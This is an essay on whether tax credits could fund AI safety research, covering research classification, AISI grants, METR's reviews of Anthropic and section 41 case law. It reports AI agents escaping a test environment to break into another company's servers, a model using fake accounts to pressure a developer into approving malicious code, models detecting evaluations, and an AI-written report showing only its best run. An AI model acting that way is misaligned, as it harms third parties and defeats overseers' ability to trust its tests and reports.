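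Interpretability research sometimes contributes to capabilities. When researchers at Stanford and elsewhere designed H3, a language model meant to handle long texts with less computation, they used a test based on Anthropic's interpretability work. Such spillovers seem smaller and less predictable than those from human feedback, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Safetywashing* left interpretability out of its analysis because the field had no well-established benchmarks.

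The case for treating red-teaming as separate from capabilities research is stronger. Blocking a jailbreak doesn't help a model solve mathematics problems, and the negative correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance suggest that developers in 2024 couldn't rely on greater capability to stop jailbreaks. Companies also have commercial reasons to block jailbreaks, so subsidies may fund work they would have done anyway, even though that work is fairly easy to classify.

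Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to classify than jailbreak tests. To find out how much a model could help a hacker, testers have to give it good tools and instructions, since a real attacker would. The software they build may also make the model better at ordinary programming. Northmere could use that software both to write a warning for its safety committee and to improve its coding product.

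### Sorting papers by topic

If trained readers could reliably tell safety research from capabilities research, a government could hire them to do it. Several groups have tried to sort AI research by topic, mostly using AI models as the readers, and the amount of safety research they count depends heavily on how they define safety.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an AI model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It counted 2,328 safety papers (4.2%). Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 safety papers (12.5%) among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities.

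The two groups studied different papers and also defined safety research differently. Strauss and colleagues included work that makes models more reliable, while the conference study put reliability and truthfulness in a separate category. Reducing a chatbot's factual errors would therefore count as safety research under the first definition but not the second. The choice of definition could determine whether a large part of a company's product budget qualified for a tax credit.

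Few studies report how far raters agree. In *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), one person and two AI models labelled 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 30% of papers safety research. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 58% of papers (0.3² + 0.7²). If they actually agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.5.

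For the category "Machine Ethics & Safety", agreement between the person and the AI models, measured by kappa, was 0.53 and 0.51, which the researchers call moderate. Kappa was above 0.7 for four of the other five categories. One reason for the lower agreement was that the categories overlap. For example, a paper about attacks that weaken a model's safeguards could count as robustness, safety or both.

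This is only a rough guide to how well officials would do. The raters were choosing among kinds of trustworthy AI research, which may be harder than telling safety from capabilities. But the papers' authors had no tax credit to gain from the label. *Safetywashing* warns that researchers may present capabilities work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, and that people often accept a paper as safety research because a safety team released it. An official or AI model that reads only a company's project summary would be relying on the claimant's own description.

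Published papers also leave out much of what companies do. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke used an AI model to classify 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. Commenters objected that these companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. A tax inspector could demand the unpublished work, but would have no tested method for sorting it into safety and capabilities research.

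### How the Alignment Project draws the line

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, had to separate safety research from capabilities research in practice when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project gives grants for alignment research. Governments, charities and AI companies fund it, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total.

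AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the scope with two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified, and to let AISI decide.

Reviewers assessed whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to meet every criterion. None of the criteria covers whether the research would also make AI systems more capable.

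At least one project that won AISI funding might well advance capabilities too. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. They want to make training more predictable so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. AISI evidently judges a project by what it contributes to alignment and tolerates some benefit to capabilities.

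AISI could work with a vague boundary because it was running a competition. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It could turn down a doubtful proposal because others were better, without deciding whether the proposal was safety research. A tax authority, by contrast, has to accept every claim that meets the legal definition and needs a legal reason to refuse one.

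The competition also took a lot of expert time. AISI assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping it improve its proposal. AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the final version so that they couldn't favour projects they had helped to shape. This is a thorough review for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. A tax authority would struggle to give every project in a $40 million claim the same attention.

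AISI pays teams monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. Teams must keep a full audit trail for staff time and submit a final report, which AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. If a team can't finish and has no good reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Papers, code and experiments all count as results, so a team can meet its obligations without making any AI system safer. That is reasonable for research, but it means the conditions mainly protect against paying for work that wasn't done.

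The funding rules in AISI's *The Alignment Project* would need to change before they could handle claims from large AI companies. Businesses may receive investment in return for shares instead of a grant, and a business that has received more than £315,000 in certain UK subsidies over three years may be ineligible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are listed as funders of the project. Applications are closed, and AISI says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

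Two smaller programmes concentrate on work that is easier to classify. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers universities and non-profits up to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyber attacks and AI misuse. AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A university team with no computing budget can make that claim more credibly than Northmere can. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and charities set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, has paid for tests of whether AI agents could hack computers or carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund received more than 100 proposals for one round of grants.

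### Paying only for clear cases

Some sceptics think no definition will work because a project's purpose is too hard to separate from its effects. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports this view, since its inventors wanted to make AI safer but also helped create one of the industry's most successful products.

Companies can also have mixed motives for safety work from the start. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety evaluations and alignment techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards, even when the techniques protect people. They distinguish washing, which exaggerates what a practice achieves, from pretext, which hides the real reason for it. Outside reviewers may be able to catch exaggeration in a finished safety claim, but a hidden motive is much harder to prove.

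The opposing view is that governments only need to identify clear cases when awarding subsidies. Laws often set workable cutoffs where differences are gradual, and US courts have long had to decide what counts as research for tax purposes. Congress could subsidize a short list of activities with little benefit to capabilities, such as jailbreak tests or experiments on small models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and exclude anything doubtful.

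A short list of eligible research would exclude most work on human feedback, but companies have strong commercial reasons to fund that work themselves. For a small subsidy, using such a list seems better justified than giving up on separating safety research from capabilities research.

If a short list gave a credit for jailbreak tests, however, Northmere would have a reason to describe ordinary product testing as red-teaming. Officials would therefore see more doubtful cases than readers of conference papers do. A list that named activities would be harder to stretch than one that named goals. For example, Northmere would find it harder to claim the credit for coding engineers under "attempts to make a finished model give instructions for a chemical weapon, with a record of each attempt" than under "research to improve robustness".

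Congress or an expert agency would also have to revise the list regularly. If the list had included learning from human feedback in 2017, the government could have been subsidising the development of ChatGPT by 2022.

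## What outside reviewers can check inside an AI company

Even if the list of subsidised activities were short and precise, somebody would have to check that companies had carried them out. The closest existing inspections are those by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, sometimes with access to a developer's confidential material. METR assesses how dangerous the models are, not how companies spend their research budgets, but a subsidy inspector would need much the same access to documents, staff and experiments.

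### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. The company rated the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its low risk rating on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its own alignment tests. It thinks each argument on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the claim were wrong, Anthropic thinks there is only a somewhat likely chance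 that it could mitigate the harm. The low rating therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic's tests would have found a serious problem.

Anthropic gave METR a fuller, internal version of its Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on that document alone, without interviews or experiments of their own, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

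METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk, as of July 2026, was low. It based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

These views are compatible, because a reviewer can think a danger unlikely without having the evidence to rule it out. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated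 any key field.

METR's reasoning matters when awarding a subsidy because a low risk rating doesn't show that safety research worked. A Northmere model too weak to do much harm would be rated low risk even if the company's safety team had achieved nothing.

### What non-public access added

Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly and been unable to tell.

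Anthropic's figures on the speed of its research are another example. In August it told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

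Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate but left out much of the company's uncertainty. A subsidy claim could mislead in the same way. Northmere could truthfully describe a project as "mainly" safety research when its own managers estimated that 51% of the work was safety research.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what models wrote and did. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.

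Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other incident as serious. A sceptic could object that Claude was checking other Claude models. Still, Anthropic found the gap in its first search only because it was about to show its records to someone else.

Anthropic has given METR access on varying terms. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could do AI research, relying mostly on data that Anthropic supplied. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

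| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, on Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit METR's draft |
| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| November, on the speed of research | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

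Anthropic said the November redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table that described what it had to leave out, as far as it could. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts couldn't offer a better interpretation because they couldn't see the evidence.

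Secrecy would be less of a problem for a government inspector, since tax authorities already handle confidential records and don't publish the evidence behind each decision. The public would then have to trust the inspector. A second reviewer could help by comparing the full and redacted versions of a report, as METR did for Anthropic. METR judged the redactions justified on balance (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

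### Access that depends on the company

METR works by invitation and relies on employees who are willing to talk to it. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain those employees' position can be.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

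Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which accused the three researchers of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". On October 9 the company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't specify what they had shared.

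The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

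Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the next evaluator may get more guarded answers, even if OpenAI had good reason to fire them.

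A subsidy law could reduce this uncertainty by listing the records a company must produce and the staff inspectors may question. Northmere's employees would then be answering a legal demand and wouldn't have to guess how much their managers wanted them to disclose. The IRS, unlike METR, can already summon records and witnesses.

### Reports written by AI

A company usually supports a claim for research money with written reports of what it did and found. Such reports have always been imperfect evidence, but a convincing one used to take a skilled person some time to write. AI models can now run experiments and write them up, so a company can produce a long technical report with little effort, even about work that achieved very little.

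Suppose Northmere has an AI model test a new way of getting a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. In five runs, the chatbot's refusal rate changes by 1, 0, 2, −1 and 8 percentage points. The average gain is 2 points, but the model's report covers only the best run, a gain of 8 points.

People also exaggerate their results, but Northmere could submit this report without meaning to deceive anyone if its staff passed on the model's account unchecked. An inspector would need the original measurements from all five runs, because a second AI-written summary could repeat the same mistake.

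### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are also becoming weaker evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Another difficulty is that many safety scores rise with general capability.

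A model that suspects a test may not be sure of it, and may still behave as it normally would. Researchers could check by comparing the cases where it was suspicious with those where it wasn't. But if it was suspicious in 96% of cases, a set of 500 would include only 20 where it wasn't. If the model misbehaved in 1% of unsuspicious cases, researchers would have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no misbehaviour in those 20.

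During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models being aware of the evaluation. A government that had paid for the training would need to know which explanation was correct.

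A model's beliefs about a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A model that attacks a system it believes is simulated might refuse to attack one it knows is real.

Governments have encountered misleading tests before. Laboratory results for refined coal, for example, misstated what happened in power plants. AI models pose a further problem because, unlike coal, they may recognise that they are being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Paying Northmere for a better safety score would therefore be risky, even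 if the company reported the score honestly.

### Checks that still work

An inspector can still learn a lot about what a company did. Payroll records show whether Northmere employed the people in its claim and what it paid them. These records help detect invented staff, but not capabilities research relabelled as safety research.

Computing records are more specific, because the software that allocates chips normally logs which account ran each job, when, and for how long. Suppose Northmere claims $6 million for red-team tests at $3 per chip-hour, which implies 2 million chip-hours. If the logs show only 500,000 chip-hours under the red team's accounts, the company has to explain the other $4.5 million. If Northmere rents the cluster, the inspector could also ask the supplier for its records, which would be harder for Northmere to alter.

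Software teams record every change to their programs, including who made it and which product it affected, and this history can help inspectors detect relabelling. If Northmere's alignment researchers made nine in ten of their changes to the coding product, the company would struggle to defend calling their work alignment research. Engineers can sometimes rewrite the dates and names in this history, so an inspector should compare it with server logs and old backups. Where AI agents write the code, the company would also need to record which employee gave them the task and why.

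Inspectors can learn a project's purpose better from interviews than from any log. They could question several engineers separately about what they were trying to learn and what result would have made them abandon the project. Engineers who had worked on safety should give similar, detailed answers. Staff surveys are a poor substitute, at least if the company designs them. In its May review, METR criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

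Repeating experiments is the most direct check on whether a reported result is real. Northmere would have to keep the model version it tested, the prompts and the settings. A model's answers vary between runs, so the inspector should compare success rates, not individual replies. If Northmere reported 12 successful jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts, a repeat that produced 9 or 15 would be consistent with chance, but one that produced 60 would need explaining. If the model detected both times that it was being tested and changed its behaviour, the repeat wouldn't correct for that.

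The inspector could repeat a random sample of the experiments rather than all of them. If one in ten experiments on a long list had never taken place, a sample of 10 would include none of those about 35% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4% of the time. The inspector would have to draw the sample, since Northmere could otherwise offer the experiments it knew would pass.

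## The US research credit: a legal definition tested in court

The IRS already uses payroll records, interviews and project files to check claims for the research credit. When a company disputes the IRS's decision, a judge has to decide whether the work was research. Arbel's proposal for an AI safety credit relies on this experience, but while the IRS and the courts have learned to separate research from ordinary business, they have not learned to distinguish one kind of research from another.

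### The four tests

The credit comes from section 41 of the US tax code. In its standard version, a company gets 20% of the amount by which its qualifying expenditure, such as researchers' wages, exceeds a base amount. The research has to pass four tests, which judges set out in detail in the Seventh Circuit's *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), a federal appeals ruling about a shipyard:

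1. The spending must be deductible as research, which means it paid for finding out something the company didn't know about how to develop, improve or design a product.
2. The information must be technological, so the work has to rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
3. The company must intend to use the information in a new or improved "business component", which can be a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention.
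4. Substantially all of the activities must belong to a process of experimentation, in which the company evaluates alternatives to settle something that was uncertain at the start.

The regulations, in eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred*, illustrate the fourth test with two companies that need software to spread requests across their web servers. One picks a standard method without testing any others, so its work doesn't qualify. The other qualifies because it finds existing methods inadequate, then designs several new ones and tests them systematically. By the same reasoning, Northmere could make its chatbot much safer by copying a published training method and still get no credit, because it wouldn't have experimented.

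Some work doesn't count even if it passes all four tests. Companies can't claim the credit for research on a product that is ready for sale, including debugging, or for routine data collection and quality-control tests. These exclusions would rule out a good deal of AI safety research. Developers often discover dangerous behaviour after they release a model, and blocking a new jailbreak in a model already on sale looks like debugging. Running a fixed set of red-team prompts on every finished model looks like quality control. A safety credit with the same exclusions would shut out some of the safety work that is easiest to classify.

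The exclusion for funded research would carry over better. A company can't claim the credit for research that a customer or government agency has paid for. The Tax Court issued a mixed ruling on this in *Smith v. Commissioner*, which concerned an architecture firm's work for clients, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The court held that the firm might claim for four sample projects in which it had kept substantial rights, but only for research costs above what the clients had paid. Similarly, if Northmere received a $1 million grant for a $3 million safety project, only the other $2 million could earn a credit.

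Software for a company's own administration, such as payroll or accounting, faces a higher standard. It must be innovative, carry significant economic risk and have no adequate commercial substitute. Some software serves both the company's administration and its customers, and the rules for this "dual function" software are the closest thing in section 41 to a rule for mixed-purpose research:

- Officials presume that the software is mainly for internal use.
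- The company can rebut this for any part that only serves outsiders.
- If it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use of what remains, it may count 25% of the spending on that remainder, provided the work is otherwise qualified research.

A safety credit could treat mixed research in the same way. Northmere's $15 million of work on human feedback would then count as $3.75 million of safety research, and a 25% credit would pay $937,500 instead of the $3.75 million due if all the work counted. The rule would limit the cost of a wrong label without requiring officials to determine the exact mix. Companies can estimate outsiders' use of software from processing time or the number of screens, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a project is about safety.

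### A purpose test that both kinds of research pass

Section 41 already has a purpose test. Experiments count if they relate to a new or improved function, performance, reliability or quality, but not if they relate to style, taste, or cosmetic or seasonal design. In one example from the regulations, a company that sells blue widgets paints samples in several shades of green and asks customers which they prefer. The work earns no credit because the question is cosmetic, even though the company doesn't know the answer in advance. The US Tax Court (2021) also refused research credits to Leon Max, a fashion designer whose company turned hand-drawn sketches into clothes.

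This test would not help an official separate safety research from capabilities research. A model that solves harder mathematics problems performs better, and one that resists jailbreaks is more reliable, so both purposes are permitted under section 41. Congress would have to write a new list of purposes for a safety credit, because customers also want reliable products and dropping "performance" while keeping "reliability" would not be enough.

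Courts may also have less practice at judging purpose than the statute suggests. In the shipyard case, the IRS accepted that the company had designed its vessels for a proper purpose. The two sides argued instead about how much of the work was experimentation.

Under the rules for internal software, officials classify the software by what the company intended when development began. If the company later improves it for sale, they treat the improvements as a separate project. Under a similar rule, the 2017 experiments with human feedback could have remained safety research, while the later work that turned the technique into a product would have needed its own classification.

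### The novelty test that the IRS withdrew

In January 2001 the IRS also adopted a novelty test, which became known as the discovery test. Research qualified only if it advanced the state of knowledge in its field, according to Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Proposed Research Credit Regs* (2001). That December the IRS proposed eliminating the test, and it issued final regulations without it in January 2004.

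A company now has to show only that the information available to it didn't establish how to make or design what it was developing. Its research doesn't have to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals. A patent is conclusive evidence that a company has discovered the kind of technological information the credit requires, but a company can claim the credit without one.

A novelty test would be particularly hard to apply to AI, because an inspector would need to know what specialists at rival companies knew at the time, and those companies keep much of their work secret. Suppose Northmere's red team spends six months developing an attack that another company found a year earlier and never published. The team's research exposed a weakness in its own model, but under the discovery test the IRS could have refused the claim. But a new way of training a stronger coding model would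 pass, because novelty doesn't depend on whether research is about safety.

Without a novelty test, the government may pay several companies to discover the same thing. This duplication is less wasteful for safety research than it sounds, because each company has to test its own models.

### Working out the 80%

"Substantially all" means at least 80% of the research activities, measured by cost or on some other reasonable basis that the company applies consistently. The calculation is:

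share = research that belongs to a process of experimentation ÷ all research on the component

If experiments make up at least 80% of the research on a component, the rest of that research also counts, provided it would be deductible as research and isn't of an excluded kind. In the regulations' example, a carmaker redesigns a vehicle's hood to save fuel. Experiments make up 85% of its work on the redesign, so it can claim for the other 15% too.

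If the share is below 80%, the claimant can apply the tests to a smaller component under the regulations' "shrinking-back rule", and can continue down to the most basic element of the product. For example, a company that fails the tests for a whole motorcycle engine may still pass for its new carburettor.

Suppose Northmere spends 20,000 staff hours developing a coding assistant, all of them on experiments. Under section 41 the share is 100%, because safety and product experiments both count. A safety credit with the same structure would put only the safety experiments on top of the fraction. Northmere's assistant includes a filter that blocks requests for malicious software, and its hours divide as follows:

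| | Safety hours | Product hours | Total hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 7,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 | 35% |
| Malware filter | 5,100 | 900 | 6,000 | 85% |
| Everything else | 1,900 | 12,100 | 14,000 | 13.6% |

The whole project fails at 35%, but the filter passes at 85%. Northmere can then claim for all 6,000 hours spent on the filter, including the 900 spent making it faster and cheaper to run. It gets nothing for the 1,900 hours of safety work in the rest of the project unless it can identify another component that passes. At $200 an hour, the filter cost $1.2 million, so a 25% credit would be worth $300,000.

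The fallback rule suits AI safety research well, because safety work is often part of a larger product. It would let a company claim for the filter without claiming for the whole assistant. However, Northmere would have a reason to define the filter broadly. With 5,100 hours of safety work, it could include up to 1,275 hours of product research, and safety work would still make up 80% of the 6,375-hour total.

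The threshold also gives companies a strong reason to relabel a small amount of work. If the filter had taken 4,700 hours of safety work and 1,300 of product work, the safety share would be 78.3% and the filter would fail the test. By relabelling 100 product hours as safety work, Northmere would reach 80% and could claim $300,000. Those 100 hours cost only $20,000. If the credit instead paid in proportion to safety hours, there would be no such jump, and relabelling an hour would add $50 to the claim.

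The result can depend on what the company measures. If the 900 product hours involved long training runs, they might account for most of the filter's computing, so the filter could pass when measured by staff hours but fail when measured by chip hours. A safety credit would have to specify the measure in advance.

### Why claims failed in court

In the US Tax Court's *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner* (2019), an Illinois flour miller lost research credits of $122,424 for one year and $116,246 for the next. Some of its projects didn't qualify because of the nature of the work. The company had tested breeders' new wheat varieties, for example, but couldn't identify any product or process of its own that it was trying to develop. It also said it had tried to run a new milling machine faster than 3,600 rotations per minute, but the manufacturer had already tested wheat at up to 4,500. The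 judge thought this was closer to maintenance than to research.

Siemer's largest problem was its records. One project involved heating flour for different times and by different methods, then testing it for bacteria. The judge found no proof that this apparent experiment followed a methodical plan to test a hypothesis, analyse the results and test again. Many of the documents had no date or known author, and only one person who had worked on the projects testified.

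The judge did reject several of the IRS's arguments. Siemer didn't need employees with science degrees to qualify for the credit, and it could face the same uncertainty for several years in a row. Both points would help an AI company, since good safety researchers may not have a relevant degree and some safety problems have remained open for years.

The shipyard case, *Little Sandy Coal*, involved a larger claim. Law360's *Little Sandy Coal Company, Inc v. CIR* (2021) puts the credit at $1.1 million, for 11 vessels of kinds the yard had never built. The two sides agreed to treat a tanker barge and a dry dock as representative. A technician estimated that production workers spent 87% of their time on the tanker building features that differed from an earlier model.

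The Seventh Circuit rejected this measure because the 80% rule applies to what employees do, not to how much of the product is new. Workers can build a new kind of ship mostly by routine welding. Similarly, engineers who built a new safety feature may not have been doing safety research.

The company had also claimed $609,276 in wages for engineers, managers and other non-production staff, using estimates of the time each had spent on research. It hadn't divided these wages between vessels. One witness called 60% a reasonable figure for the lead engineer, but he also managed payrolls, dealt with clients and prepared bids. The Tax Court had tried a calculation for the tanker that assumed all of these wages were for experiments on that vessel, and that none of the $2,505,491 in production wages were:

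609,276 ÷ (609,276 + 2,505,491) = 19.6%

The appeals judges thought the Tax Court was wrong to rule out production wages altogether. Building a prototype can be part of an experiment if the company uses it to evaluate alternatives. The company still lost because it had no records showing which work met that description. Some parts of the vessels had gone through several redesigns and might have qualified separately, but the court couldn't apply the fallback rule because the company had claimed for whole vessels, with no breakdown by part.

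In December 2024 the US Tax Court (2024) rejected a research credit claim by Phoenix Design Group, an engineering firm, because it found that none of the firm's three projects involved qualified research.

In *George v. Commissioner* (2026), the US Tax Court ruled partly in favor of a poultry producer that had claimed research credits for seven trials between 2012 and 2014. The business processed about 3.5 million chickens a week, tracked the cost of each flock to a fraction of a penny and revised its feed recipes weekly. The judge asked which came first, "the research or the research credit study?" The main dispute was whether the business had run experiments, or had picked through routine data afterwards and presented the results as experiments.

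According to Parker Tax Publishing's *Poultry Processor Scores Partial Win on Research Credits in Tax Court* (2026), the judge allowed credits for some of the work on disease resistance but rejected other claims as after-the-fact distortions of routine data. The owners did not have to pay the penalties still in dispute because they had relied in good faith on professional tax advice. In the view of the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the findings depended entirely on the quality of the documentation.

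It is often hard to tell whether a company did no real research or only kept poor records of it. If a poultry producer changes its feed and fewer birds fall ill, the records may look the same whether it was testing a hypothesis or running the farm as usual. An AI company has the same problem on a larger scale, because it logs almost everything its products do. At the end of the year, Northmere could look for a product update that coincided with fewer harmful answers and call it a safety trial. An inspector could rule that out if Northmere had to produce a plan written before the update.

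The poultry ruling is also relevant to Meta's argument that its AI data centres are "pilot models". KPMG reports that the court let the producer count the full cost of raising chickens that served as pilot models, even though the producer hadn't claimed any wages. That should encourage companies with expensive prototypes. But under *Little Sandy Coal*, making a prototype isn't enough to pass the experimentation test, so Meta may have to explain what alternatives it was testing.

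None of these cases can show how common false claims are, because they reached court only after the IRS had challenged them.

### Estimating past research

Companies can also inflate a credit by understating their past research spending. In the standard version of section 41, the base amount is a fixed percentage of the company's average sales over the previous four years. That percentage comes from the company's past ratio of research spending to sales, so a lower figure for past research lowers the base and produces a larger credit. The base can't be less than half of current research spending.

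Siemer originally reported a percentage of 3%. After hiring accountants to prepare research credit studies, it filed amended returns reporting 0.2%. It couldn't find the relevant records, so the accountants relied on interviews with employees.

A company with average sales of $100 million spends $2 million on research. If its base is set at 3% of sales, the base is $3 million and the company gets no credit. If it is set at 0.2% of sales, the formula gives $200,000, but the 50% floor raises the base to $1 million. The company then gets 20% of the remaining $1 million of spending, which is $200,000.

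According to KPMG, the court in the poultry case rejected estimates of past research that lacked a sufficient factual basis, and the producer had to use a lower credit rate. A safety credit that rewarded increases in spending would face the same problem in its first year.

### Reporting each project

The IRS has responded to vague claims by requiring more detail when companies file. It began with refunds, which companies often seek years after the work, sometimes after a consultant tells them it might qualify. A company that wants a refund must now identify every business component in its claim and the research activities for each, and give its total spending on wages, supplies and contractors for the year. If it leaves something out, it has 45 days to correct the claim under a transition rule that the IRS (2025) has extended to January 10, 2027.

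Section G of Form 6765, the form for claiming the credit, has a broader requirement that companies break down their spending by business component. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) make Section G optional for tax years that began before 2026 and mandatory for later ones, with exceptions for some small claimants. For example, companies can skip it on an original return if they have no more than $1.5 million of qualifying expenditure and no more than $50 million of gross receipts.

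The requirement could still change. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Mulling Tweak to Panned R&D Tax Credit Form Requirement* (2026) quotes an IRS adviser as saying in March 2026 that it was "still being evaluated". In November, Hehle's *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study* (2026) still advised accountants that it would apply to 2026 returns, which companies will file from 2027.

The IRS had already reduced its demands after complaints. The law firm Winthrop counted more than 600 new data points in the proposed Section G. Under a draft of the current instructions, companies list their components from the most expensive down and can stop once they cover 80% of their qualifying expenditure or reach 50 components. They report the rest as a single total. This works well for a company with a few large projects but less well for one with many small ones. If Northmere divided its $40 million claim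 into 400 projects of $100,000 each, it would have to list only 50 of them, covering 12.5% of the claim.

The IRS also dropped a requirement that would have been more useful for a safety credit. According to JD Supra, an earlier draft asked companies to explain what information they were seeking from each component, but original returns no longer need this explanation. Without it, an inspector could see that Northmere had spent $1.2 million on a malware filter but not what its researchers were trying to learn. A safety credit would need such an explanation for every large project, although companies like Northmere would still write it themselves.

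### The argument over paperwork

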